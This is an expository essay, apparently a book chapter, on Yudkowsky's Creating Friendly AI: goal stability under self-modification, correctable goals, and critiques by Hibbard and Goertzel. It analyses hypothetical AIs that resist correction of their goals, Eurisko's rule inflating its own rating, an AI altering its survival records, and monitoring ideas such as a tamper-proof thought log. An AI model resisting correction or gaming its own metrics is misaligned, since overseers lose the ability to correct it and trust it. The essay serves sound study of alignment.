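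Yudkowsky applied the same standard to the past. Before the first atomic test, physicists allegedly put the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million, and some of them later wrote a paper to show it could not happen. But he knew of nobody who had considered whether Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, might improve itself out of control. Yudkowsky found this disturbing, however small the risk, because he thought a danger to the whole planet was always worth taking seriously. He also pointed out that Eurisko's only safeguard had been its inability to improve itself that fast.

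The same caution affected the timetable. *What is Friendly AI?* advises anyone working on Friendliness to prepare for needing it in five years, even though a cautious forecaster in 2001 might have said that AI would arrive in thirty. It draws a comparison with the Y2K bug, which arose because programmers stored years as two digits. Using four digits from the start would have cost almost nothing, but the later repairs were very expensive.

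This method answers part of Vinge's challenge because it lets a designer work without knowing which future will arrive. But it depends on ranking the possible futures by difficulty. An engineer can do this with trucks, because a bridge that holds a heavy truck will also hold a light one. Some of Yudkowsky's cases are harder to rank. Programmers who expect the AI to pass human level within a few hours may build it to make large decisions without consulting anyone. That independence could make the AI more dangerous in a slow transition, when people have years to notice its mistakes, so a design for the fast case might not suit the slow one.

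This difficulty was smaller for Yudkowsky because he thought a fast transition was the most likely kind as well as the most demanding, so he was already preparing for what he expected. Someone who expected a slow transition would have to give something up to follow his advice.

The method also fails if the designers know nothing about what their design will face. An engineer who believed that anything might cross her bridge, including objects of infinite weight, could not build it. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that designers can always choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. For example, he was not sure that anything programmers put into the first AI to take off would last if that AI was stupid enough. Strong unknowability is also an assumption of this kind, because it gives designers no information about what their design must withstand.

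### The Transition Guide

Yudkowsky's most direct reply to Vinge was that people only have to design a mind that can take them to the world after the Singularity, not that world itself. He called this mind the Transition Guide and defined it as a Friendly seed AI that has become superintelligent, with whatever tools it needs to see what comes after the Singularity and help humanity through the change.

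In January 2000, Yudkowsky had already defined success as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". The new requirement was that this mind be Friendly.

He stated the reasoning most fully at the end of the last main chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, where he warned readers not to forget the "core of unknowability at the center of the Singularity". There might be crises that people could no more anticipate than a dog could anticipate the stock market. But the mind that people sent to face them would at least begin as something humans could understand. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

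1. People cannot foresee the problems that will arise after the Singularity.
2. They can understand the mind that they send to deal with those problems.
3. If that mind is at least as wise and as altruistic as a human, it will deal with the problems at least as well as a human would.
4. So people can improve their prospects by designing the mind well, even though they cannot foresee the problems.

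Parents do something similar when they choose a guardian for their children in a will. They do not know which illnesses or quarrels the guardian will face, so they choose someone sensible who loves the children rather than trying to write instructions for each one. If they have judged the person correctly, their ignorance of the future does much less harm.

The argument separates ignorance of future circumstances from ignorance of the minds that will act in them, a distinction missing from Vinge's short statements. People can know almost nothing about the circumstances, as long as they know enough about the mind they have made. But strong unknowability applies to both, because the Guide will be part of the world after the Singularity. The argument therefore works only if people can know something about at least one superhuman mind.

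The second step is the weak one. People may well understand the seed AI when they switch it on, because they will have written it. By the time it becomes the Transition Guide, it will have rewritten itself many times. It will also be a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky's glossary describes even a much smaller advance on human intelligence as "fundamentally incomprehensible". The guardian in the will stays recognisably the same person, so for the comparison to hold, the programmers need some reason to think that the AI's goals will stay the same while the rest of its mind changes. The four steps don't provide one.

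The word "guide" also understates this mind's role. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have to decide "not only the future, but how much of the future should be decided". He saw no good reason for it not to race to superintelligence and take as much physical power as it could. He argued that people rightly fear anyone who does this, but only because humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, which an AI would lack unless somebody put it there.

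He thought the Guide would probably become, or create, a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in human space. People could do whatever they liked, except that it would be physically impossible to kill, harm or alter anyone without consent. He argued for it by imagining the alternative, in which each new superintelligence runs a separate community by its own rules. Most of these communities might be good, but if new ones kept appearing, one would eventually attack the others. Another might torture its inhabitants behind perfect defences, and nobody outside could stop it.

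This is a detailed, reasoned prediction about the world after the Singularity, which Yudkowsky described as an "absolute unknown". He kept the prediction out of the design. He wrote that programmers do not decide whether there will be a Sysop. They give the AI its basic values, and once it knows the facts, it works out whether those values call for one. If the argument about the playing cards is wrong, a Friendly AI should notice and do something else.

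That division of labour protects the design from bad forecasts, but people could still be harmed by mistakes in the design itself. If the programmers choose a guardian badly, a court can appoint another one. Nobody could replace a Guide that controlled all the matter in the solar system, so a mistake in its values might last as long as the Guide did. Even a mind that only has to get humanity through the singularity needs values that are good enough for what comes after.

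### Goals that can be corrected

Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that the horizon is a reason to build an AI that can find and correct mistakes in its goals, rather than give it a final definition of good. If people cannot foresee what later minds will learn, any final definition they write now is probably wrong somewhere.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky connected this to Vinge by quoting the passage that had introduced him to the Singularity. He then considered how often people had been wrong about the grounds for their choices. He thought that without the arguments he had learned in the previous five years he would "get everything wrong", and that he had at least as many fundamental arguments still to discover. Friendly AI therefore strongly emphasized matching or exceeding human ability at philosophy, rather than just specifying "some particular brand of altruism".

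Factual mistakes are the easier ones to correct. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A programmer there can give the AI the goal of reducing accidents and let it find out which side to use, without settling the dispute herself. Much of what people do not know about the world after the singularity may be factual in the same way, and a goal that refers to results can still work despite that ignorance.

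Mistakes in the values themselves are harder to correct. The Institute's *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose absolute goal is to paint cars green. If the managers decide they want red cars, the AI judges the change by its present goal, predicts that accepting it would mean painting fewer cars green, and resists. An AI that treats its goal as a best guess about what people want can accept the correction, even if its programmers never anticipated a change of colour.

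Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had the wrong idea of what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them did. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, based on a completely different philosophy, the AI should be able to redesign itself to match. He was describing an ideal, and he set aside for the moment whether an AI that could rethink its morality would be more likely to lose it.

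The strength of the argument depends on that question. Suppose the programmers' definition has a 60 per cent chance of being badly wrong about the later world, and the ability to revise goals either corrupts them or fixes any error. If the chance of corruption is 20 per cent, a correctable AI turns out well 80 per cent of the time and a fixed one 40 per cent. If the chance of corruption is 70 per cent, the correctable AI turns out well only 30 per cent of the time, so the fixed goal is better. The less people know about the later world, the stronger the case for correction, provided that they know something about how reliable the correcting process is.

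Yudkowsky's own record supports the claim that early definitions go wrong. In 2001 he summarised Friendliness largely in terms of individual volition, meaning that the AI should not do things to people against their will and should try to fulfil their requests. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness aims at. He joked that the update should not become obsolete until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that this had actually taken two days. An AI locked into his 2001 definition would have kept one that he wanted to replace three years later.

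An AI also needs a way to tell a correction from damage. In 1998 Yudkowsky had hoped that objective morality would provide one, but in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he looked to human beings instead. The AI would learn from the mental processes that all humans use to form their philosophies, so that it could improve its values in ways people could recognise as improvements. It would not take orders from its programmers, and once it matured, their morality would count for no more than anyone else's. He compared the intended AI to Martin Luther King and contrasted it with a robot that obeys instructions.

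He thought that people agreed on enough to make a start. If 95 per cent of them would object to an AI wiping out the human species, the programmers have at least one definite thing to avoid. This knowledge is modest, but it applies both before and after the singularity. It becomes less definite if Vinge was right that minds will merge and copy themselves, because people may then disagree about whether a change has preserved humanity or ended it.

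Yudkowsky required only that an AI handle any philosophical crisis "as well and as altruistically as a human". He meant a discovery that overturns what the AI learned from its programmers, perhaps because they shared a prejudice that none of them had noticed. He thought such a crisis would resemble a complete breakdown of the AI's Friendliness in every way, "except that the AI is right". A human intelligent enough to follow the AI's reasoning would find no errors in it.

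If the AI announced that everything its makers had taught it about morality was mistaken, and began to act on something else, few people watching would be intelligent enough to tell whether it had understood something they could not or had malfunctioned. In 1998 Yudkowsky had been willing to assume that a superintelligence which exterminated people would have an excellent reason. Now he wanted the programmers to make sure of the AI's values before it reached that point. He still counted greater intelligence among the three things that might bring it safely through a crisis, along with a feature of the goal system and a programme of tests.

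## How goals were meant to survive self-improvement

Yudkowsky's plan required an AI to start as a program that people understood and to reach superintelligence with the same goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he argued that a seed AI would keep its goals however many times it rewrote itself, because it would see no advantage in changing them. But this tendency would protect bad goals as well as good ones, so he also had to explain how an AI could correct mistakes in its goals.

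He divided the design of a Friendly AI into three problems. Content was which decisions the AI should make, acquisition was how to get it to learn this, and structure was how to get it to want to learn it. He thought programmers would almost certainly get some of the content wrong. He concentrated on structure because an AI that wants to know what Friendliness is can help correct their mistakes.

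### How desirability passes between goals

An AI values a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to something else. Deep Blue, for example, counted the pieces on the board because the side with more pieces usually wins, but pieces have no value in chess except in helping a player win.

In Yudkowsky's design, desirability flows backwards along predictions. Suppose an AI expects a world in which A happens to be worth 23.75 and a world without A to be worth 8.94. The desirability of A is the difference, 14.81. If an event E would bring A about, E is desirable too, by an amount that depends on how much difference it makes:

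$$D(E) = [P(A \text{ if } E) - P(A \text{ if not } E)] \times D(A)$$

If E gives A an 83 per cent chance of happening, and A would not happen otherwise, E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the AI then learns that a world with A is worth only 19, A's desirability drops to 10.06 and E's to 8.35. These values change without anyone having to edit the subgoal, because a subgoal's value is only a prediction about the supergoal.

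Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI whose goal is to cause a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light often come before loud noises. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that flashes cause noises and that, if they do, a flash works 95 per cent of the time. It flashes its computer monitor, and nothing happens. Of 100 equally likely possible worlds, the AI can now rule out the 76 in which the flash would have caused a noise. That leaves 4 in which flashes cause noises and 20 in which they don't, so the probability falls to 4/24, or about 17 per cent. After another failure it is about 1 per cent, and flashing the monitor is no longer worth the effort. The AI drops the subgoal of making flashes, but its goal of causing a noise is unchanged.

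In a Friendly AI, Friendliness would be the only supergoal. The AI would want to improve itself because it predicted that a more capable Friendly AI would do more good. Self-improvement usually makes an AI more capable, and a more capable Friendly AI can usually do more good, but Yudkowsky pointed out that this reasoning has exceptions. For example, a rewrite that made the AI faster by deleting its concern for people would make it more capable but do no good, so an AI that reasoned correctly would not want it.

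Yudkowsky used the same structure to answer people who feared that a subgoal such as curiosity might take over. A subgoal in this design cannot promote itself, because the AI rates every action, including every change to its own program, by its predicted effect on Friendliness. This answer depends on the AI having a tidy goal structure, which Yudkowsky admitted human beings lack. He could not identify one level of the mind that holds a person's supergoals, and he called the whole arrangement a "godawful mess".

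### Why an AI would keep its goals

A seed AI can rewrite any part of itself, including its goals. Yudkowsky argued that it would decide whether to change its goals the same way it decides everything else, by predicting the results and judging them by its current goals. The changed AI might approve of the change, but it doesn't exist yet, so its approval plays no part in the decision.

Imagine a hospital AI whose goal is for as many patients as possible to survive. It considers two changes to its program.

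| Proposed change | Patients treated each month | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 760 |
| Faster scheduling, same goal | 900 | 855 |
| New goal of treating as many patients as possible | 1,000 | 700 |

The present AI judges the change in the last row by how many patients survive. It rejects the change because 60 more people would die each month than if it left itself alone, even though an AI with the new goal would approve of treating 200 more patients than before. By the same standard, it accepts the faster scheduling. In this way, its abilities could change completely while its goal stayed the same. Yudkowsky later made the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, knowing that he would then kill them.

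Yudkowsky also expected a seed AI to restore useful parts that somebody had removed. If a programmer deleted its sorting routine, it would write another, because it would still have things to sort. But if someone deleted the hospital AI's supergoal that patients survive, the AI would have no remaining reason to restore it. The argument that an AI would not discard its supergoal therefore no longer applies once the supergoal is gone.

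The argument also doesn't imply that an AI values its goals for their own sake. The hospital AI would accept the new goal if doing so somehow led to 900 survivors. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro discussed such cases in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and argued that most goal-seeking systems, whoever builds them, will try to protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes. His example was an agent that loves books and faces an arsonist who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent will go to great lengths to prevent the change, because its future self would destroy the books it now wants to preserve.

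Omohundro listed three exceptions. An agent might have a preference about its own utility function, such as wanting a different one. It might discard parts of the function that it never expects to use, if storing them takes up much of its resources. It might also change its goals to influence others, for example by acquiring a real desire for revenge to deter attacks. In each case the agent makes the change because its present goals favour it.

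### When the argument holds

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the argument by comparing three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it will willingly switch to one that gives everything the highest score. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but ignores that changing itself will change how it acts, so it doesn't recognize harmful changes and may make one by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts what its changed self will do. The paper proves that this agent makes only changes that do no harm by its present standards.

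The proof covers idealised agents with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that changing the agent affects the world only through the agent's later actions, which rules out Omohundro's exceptions. A real AI would have to meet several conditions that the proof assumes.

An AI's goals must refer to the world, not to something inside the AI. Lenat's program Eurisko, which gave its own rules numerical ratings, shows what can go wrong otherwise. One rule quickly rose to almost the highest possible rating. Lenat's team found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. The ratings were supposed to measure usefulness, but a rule could raise its own rating without being useful. Similarly, a hospital AI whose goal was a high number in its survival records could change the number.

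(Another of Eurisko's rules concluded that all rules written by the machine were terrible and should go. It was written by the machine itself, and luckily it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.)

The AI must also accurately predict how it would act after the change. The hospital AI rejects the new goal because it foresees 700 survivors. If it wrongly expected 900, it would accept the new goal and no longer have the old one, by which it would judge the change a mistake.

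Finally, the AI must be able to make the change it intends and no other. Yudkowsky thought that evolving an AI by random mutation would fail this test. If programmers copy an AI many times, mutate the copies blindly and keep those that play the best chess, the surviving copies will lose any feature that does not help them win, including Friendliness. No mind predicts what each mutation will do, so the AI cannot reject those that conflict with its present goals.

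Lenat solved his problem by preventing Eurisko from modifying a small part of its code. Yudkowsky thought this would work for a young AI, but he did not expect it to constrain a mature one that could rewrite anything. He wanted the AI itself to see harmful changes as undesirable.

### Goals as hypotheses

An AI that protects its goals will also protect a mistake in them, as the car-factory AI did when it resisted painting cars red. Yudkowsky dramatised the problem in a series of short scenes. A programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, and it sets out to turn the universe into copies of him. When he objects, it refuses to change because changing would mean fewer copies. Another AI's goal is to make him satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain. A better design accepts his correction, but it converts the American Midwest while he is talking. Only the AI in the last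 scene stops to ask him what he meant.

His main remedy was "external reference semantics", in which an AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, Friendliness, rather than as the definition of Friendliness. Someone searching for buried treasure treats her map the same way. If a friend tells her the map is wrong, she is glad to correct it, because she wants the treasure. She also has no reason to draw a cross where she is standing, since that would not put treasure there.

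Yudkowsky compared three ways of writing the AI's goal. If the goal is to satisfy whatever is stored under the label "Friendliness", the AI can replace the contents with something easier to satisfy. If the goal is a fixed description, the AI won't cheat like this, but it will resist correction. If the goal is the thing the description approximates, the AI has a reason both to leave the description alone and to listen when people say it is wrong.

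He described the correction itself with Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose an AI considers two hypotheses about what its makers want. Under $H_1$, which it gives a probability of 0.9, it should do whatever its users ask. Under $H_2$, which it gives 0.1, it should refuse requests that would hurt other people. A programmer then sees it preparing to carry out a harmful request and tells it to stop. The AI thinks that she is 20 times likelier to say this if $H_2$ is true, so

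$$P(H_2 \text{ after the correction}) = \frac{0.1 \times 20}{0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{2}{2.9} \approx 0.69.$$

The AI now thinks its old goal was probably wrong. If a second programmer independently says the same thing, the probability rises to about 0.98.

The AI also has a reason to want the programmers to be able to correct it. Suppose the programmer would object 80 per cent of the time if $H_2$ is true and 4 per cent of the time if $H_1$ is true, the same ratio of 20 to 1. If the AI prevents her from objecting and acts on its best guess, $H_1$, it has a 90 per cent chance of pursuing the right goal. If it listens, and switches to $H_2$ only when she objects, it is right 96 per cent of the time if $H_1$ is true and 80 per cent of the time if $H_2$ is true. Its overall chance of being right is then 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 94.4 per cent. An AI that was certain of $H_1$ would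 gain nothing by listening.

This all depends on the ratio of 20, which reflects how reliable the AI thinks its programmers are. If it thought them equally likely to object whichever hypothesis was true, it would ignore their objections. They can tell it that they are reliable, but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, unreliable programmers would say the same. If the AI read about human nature on the internet and concluded that there was a 0.2 per cent chance that its makers were too biased to trust, nothing they said could raise its confidence in them above 99.8 per cent. That would do little harm, but it would be much worse if the AI caught them in a deliberate lie, because it might then doubt everything they had taught it. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to exaggerate, even to make an AI safer.

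He also warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If typing a certain word simply raises the weight on a goal, the AI may learn to want people to type that word, which would make the signal its real supergoal.

### Learning the reasons behind human values

An AI with external reference semantics listens to its programmers, but it may not know where their moral views come from. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each to its destination at 40 miles an hour. For vehicle 4,145, someone types 39 by mistake. If the AI treats the instructions as unrelated facts, it has no reason to suspect an error. If it works out that the programmers have one general rule in mind, it can guess what they meant and keep following the rule even if they are no longer there to instruct it.

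Yudkowsky wanted the AI to learn the causes of people's moral views, which he called "shapers". A belief in equality is one shaper. A deeper one is the habit of asking for a reason whenever someone proposes to treat one person differently from everyone else. He asked readers to imagine a proposal that an AI should care less about people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would reject this at once, although nobody taught them a rule about surnames.

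If the AI knows why a programmer holds a view, it can correct the view without discarding what she cares about. Suppose she tells a hospital AI never to interrupt a surgeon, because she wants patients to live and believes that interruptions kill them. The AI finds that a short warning about a drug allergy saves lives. It keeps her concern for patients, corrects her factual belief about interruptions and arrives at a better rule.

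People often can't explain their moral views, so Yudkowsky proposed "anchors" for these cases. If a programmer says that something is wrong but is not sure why, the AI records that she probably has a reason that neither of them has found. If it later refutes the argument she gave, it keeps looking for the missing reason instead of concluding that the thing is acceptable.

An AI that studies the causes of human morality will find hatred, loyalty to one's own group and a tendency to make excuses among them, so it needs some way to decide which causes to copy. Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI could use some of these causes, or "shapers", to judge others. Most people think less of one of their opinions once they understand that hatred produced it. He thought that an AI which began by approving of altruism and disapproving of rationalisation could sort out the rest. But someone committed above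 all to his family's honour might sort the same causes differently, so the result depends on the AI's starting point.

To make the AI depend less on the particular people who built it, Yudkowsky divided a human being into three layers. The first contains what nearly all humans share, the second contains abilities and emotions that vary in strength from person to person, and the third contains an individual's own beliefs and memories. He wanted the AI's final values to rest on the first two layers, combined across all of humanity. He expected selfish wishes mostly to cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would add up.

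This idea is attractive, but he gave no calculation to support it. People's selfish wishes favour different people, but many altruistic people also disagree about what would help others. A hostility that most people share, such as a wish to see wrongdoers suffer, might add up just as well as kindness.

### Treating the program as evidence

The design described so far lets the AI correct what its programmers told it and the reasoning behind it, but the programmers may also have made mistakes in designing the goal system, including the parts that make the corrections. To address such mistakes, Yudkowsky proposed "causal validity semantics", in which the AI examines how it came to have each of its features and whether its programmers intended them.

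Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its own code only as evidence of what a programmer thought the code should be, with no special authority. It would then treat a programming error, or a bit of memory flipped by radiation, as someone typing "friendly" treats a stray "q" after the "fr": she deletes it because she didn't intend it. A programmer could give the AI a lasting craving for ice cream by writing it into the program only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" would have worked just as well.

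Yudkowsky hoped this feature of the goal system would let an AI survive a philosophical crisis, or adopt a better design if its makers thought of one.

The design relied on a rule that an effect cannot have greater validity than its causes. If the AI discovered that its makers' purpose was worthless, it could not keep the purpose they had given it without inconsistency. The rule would stop the AI from deciding that its makers were wrong about everything and then pursuing some stray goal they had put in by accident.

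But Yudkowsky saw that if nothing can be more valid than its causes, no goal is valid, including whatever goal made this rule seem worth following. The AI came from its programmers, the programmers came from evolution, and evolution began with chemicals that had no purposes. He had once hoped that objective morality would solve this problem. Now he proposed that the AI use its whole system of values to judge each part, as human philosophers do, and he called this process "renormalization".

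An AI that examines its own values can remove a goal that conflicts with the rest of the system, but it cannot show this way that the system as a whole is good. A thoroughly cruel AI might examine its values one by one and approve of them all. Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable and that the AI would need a core of good values to begin with. He called his conclusion recent and very tentative, and said he was still "slightly shaky" on part of it.

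### Getting the AI to help

Yudkowsky wanted "unity of will", in which an AI and its programmers agree about what to do, including how to guard against the AI itself. He did not want programmers to control an AI against its will, because he thought each increase in its intelligence would then make it more dangerous, and they would need further controls to protect the first ones.

He thought they could agree if both considered the AI as an outsider would. If asked about another new and untested AI, a young AI would probably recommend safeguards. It should recommend the same ones for itself because, unlike a human, it need not be biased in its own favour.

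For example, suppose an AI estimates a 5 per cent chance that its goals will go wrong. Its work is worth 100 if they stay right, but it will do 100 worth of damage if they go wrong, so the expected value is 95 − 5, or 90. A safeguard would reduce the value of its work to 99 but prevent all the damage, raising the expected value to 0.95 × 99, or about 94. The AI should therefore prefer to have the safeguard, even though it hinders its work.

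However, if the AI put the chance of failure below about 1 per cent, it would calculate that the safeguard was not worth having. Yudkowsky expected a young AI to accept its programmers' estimate instead of its own, because they would be better judges. An AI whose goals had already gone wrong would not cooperate, so the AI would have to help build the safeguards before that happened.

One of his suggestions was a permanent record of the AI's thoughts that people could read and the AI could not alter. If the AI ever decided to hide something, the record would show that decision before the AI could act on it. This works only if the thought is visible in the record and people recognise what it means.

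Yudkowsky also proposed "wisdom tournaments", in which an AI solves a problem and then solves it again with part of its knowledge or reasoning disabled. He had worked through several philosophical upheavals that nobody had prepared him for, and he worried that an AI with a good upbringing might never learn to do the same. In a tournament, the AI would ask how it would have coped if a known problem had come as a surprise. If it would have failed, it would look for a general method it could plausibly have had at the time, rather than just memorise the right answer.

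In the hardest tournaments, the AI would imagine itself with faulty hardware, false beliefs, bad moral advice and "an instinct to kill and destroy". Running such a version would be dangerous. Yudkowsky's best idea was for the AI to imagine the flawed version's thoughts one at a time, and stop if that version began to think about escaping. He wanted one layer of protection that could handle problems twice as bad as anyone expected, and another that could handle problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, he said, the programmers should give up on tournaments, perhaps permanently.

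### Objections

Readers praised the book when it came out. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked both the design and the Institute's politics in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003).

He argued that corporations and governments would own the largest AIs and give them their owners' values: profit, or political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement and government regulation could make these organisations protect everyone's interests. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world, and the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it values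 that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean".

Yudkowsky was right that even a selfish organisation will not get what it wants if it can't control its AI's values. But his confidence in the people who can control those values is only a guess about their character. Knowing how to build an AI that serves everyone does not give a person a reason to build it, and her employer may want something else.

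Hibbard also complained that the Institute had not defined its main terms. In its guidelines, the Institute told programmers to build an AI that could recognise "valid" causes, "good" decisions and "mistaken" goals, but gave no strict standard for any of them. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that the book was "confessedly incomplete" and that a finished theory would have to refer only to things in the physical world, information reaching the AI and computations it could perform. He was alarmed that he did not have such a theory. Every remedy in the book requires the AI to distinguish a correction from a corruption, so this is a large concession.

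Hibbard made the related objection that only a superintelligence could study humanity well enough to separate the three layers of the human mind, so the definition of Friendliness would not be available while the AI was still developing. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the world. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmers said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He accepted that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. But by his own argument, once an AI can protect its goals, it will protect whatever goals it has. Before then, its early teachers would have to succeed at least in making it want to be corrected.

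Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about learning. Hibbard thought that intelligence needed sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as well as Bayesian reasoning. Yudkowsky replied that reinforcement follows from Bayesian reasoning, as when the AI gives up flashing its monitor. An ideal reasoner would learn that way, but builders don't have to design their AI to do so. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement, and nobody writes goals into them as a list of hypotheses with probabilities.

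Later in the same exchange, Hibbard (2003) objected to controlling an AI's thoughts about itself. He wanted its learning and reasoning to be accurate, and thought that safety should come from its values. In 2001 he had proposed building AIs to recognize human happiness from the way people express it. Yudkowsky thought this would be disastrous, and wrote in 2004 that an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard's proposal has the same weakness he found in Yudkowsky's, because "happiness" needs a definition as much as "good" does.

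Goertzel doubted that specific goals would survive repeated self-modification. In "Encouraging a Positive Transcension" (2004), he suspected that concern for humans in particular would be less likely to last than more abstract principles such as joy, growth and choice. Even an AI that tries to keep a goal has to translate it into a new design at every rewrite, and each translation may change the goal slightly.

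If an AI has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving its goal each time it rewrites itself, the goal has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. But a more intelligent AI should make fewer mistakes. If the risk of losing the goal starts at 1 per cent and halves with every rewrite, the goal has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving any number of them. Yudkowsky needed the AI's accuracy to improve quickly enough, but he did not show that it would.

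In 2004 Yudkowsky still thought that keeping a well-specified goal fixed in a self-modifying system was "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought finding a goal whose pursuit would not wipe out humanity was much harder. Later work on whether an AI can trust a smarter successor proved harder than he expected.

Goertzel eventually proposed his own solution, a design called GOLEM, which he published in 2014. It was meant to keep its original goals while it became much more intelligent, or else to stop acting altogether. So he did not think preserving goals was impossible, but he was more sceptical of the Institute's claim that an advanced AI would probably end in disaster unless its makers could prove it was Friendly. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he wrote that he had not found a clear logical argument for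 this claim and had to construct one himself.

Yudkowsky became a harsher critic of *Creating Friendly AI* than Goertzel was. He later wrote that he considered everything he had produced up to 2002, including the book, "completely obsolete". But he kept the argument about goal stability. He continued to use the example of Gandhi's pill, and described his research as a search for a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying.

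In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky also replaced his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B. The AI would extend this reasoning to people's moral views and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely. As in external reference semantics, the AI has to discover its goal and may get it wrong, but it now looks to what people would want on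 reflection instead of to layers of the mind. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard considered this an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good", though he thought that Yudkowsky was still neglecting politics. The proposal left open how to program the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky wrote that choosing a goal was pointless without a technical method for giving it to an AI.

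## Predicting results without predicting actions

To choose goals for a superintelligence, people have to know something about a mind whose thoughts they cannot follow. In 2001 nobody had fully explained how they could. Bostrom had sketched his track hypothesis and Yudkowsky had proposed the Transition Guide, but Yudkowsky did not set out a complete answer to Vinge until 2007 and 2008. He argued that someone who cannot predict what a smarter agent will do may still be able to predict the outcome.

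### Three schools

In September 2007 Yudkowsky published "Three Major Singularity Schools" on the blog of the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. He complained that people were mashing three separate theses into "Singularity paste". Each school had a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil, John Smart) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
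| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the later future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one other on average, which soon produces superintelligence |

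The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky thought the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, if smarter-than-human AI arrives before 2099, using Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to make predictions about that year contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, which rules out any such prediction. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would no longer follow the old curve. Those two strong claims also conflict with each other, since a forecast that minds will improve until they reach physical limits is a forecast about the world after the Singularity.

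The core Event Horizon claim is close to weak unknowability, and the strong claim adds an argument for strong unknowability. The argument starts from chess. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making them, so predicting its moves requires playing at its level. The later article *Vingean uncertainty* calls this Vinge's Principle. But this makes the future unpredictable only if nobody can predict a result without predicting the actions that lead to it. In 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he rejected that assumption.

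### The chess example

Yudkowsky published *Expected Creative Surprises* on 24 October 2008, according to *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a later notice for readers of his old posts. He developed the chess example in another post, *Belief in Intelligence*, in which Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a weaker grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same next move for either player in a given position. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, which lets him make a testable prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

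Information theory gives a way to compare the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the uncertainty is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose a club player faces a much stronger opponent who has 30 legal moves. If she thinks each move is equally likely, her uncertainty about which one the opponent will choose is $\log_2 30$, or about 4.9 bits.

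For the result, she can use Elo ratings, the numbers that chess organisations use to measure playing strength. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

With an advantage of 400 rating points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A draw counts as half a point, so this is the player's chance of winning only if we ignore draws. If we do, the uncertainty about the result is about 0.44 bits.

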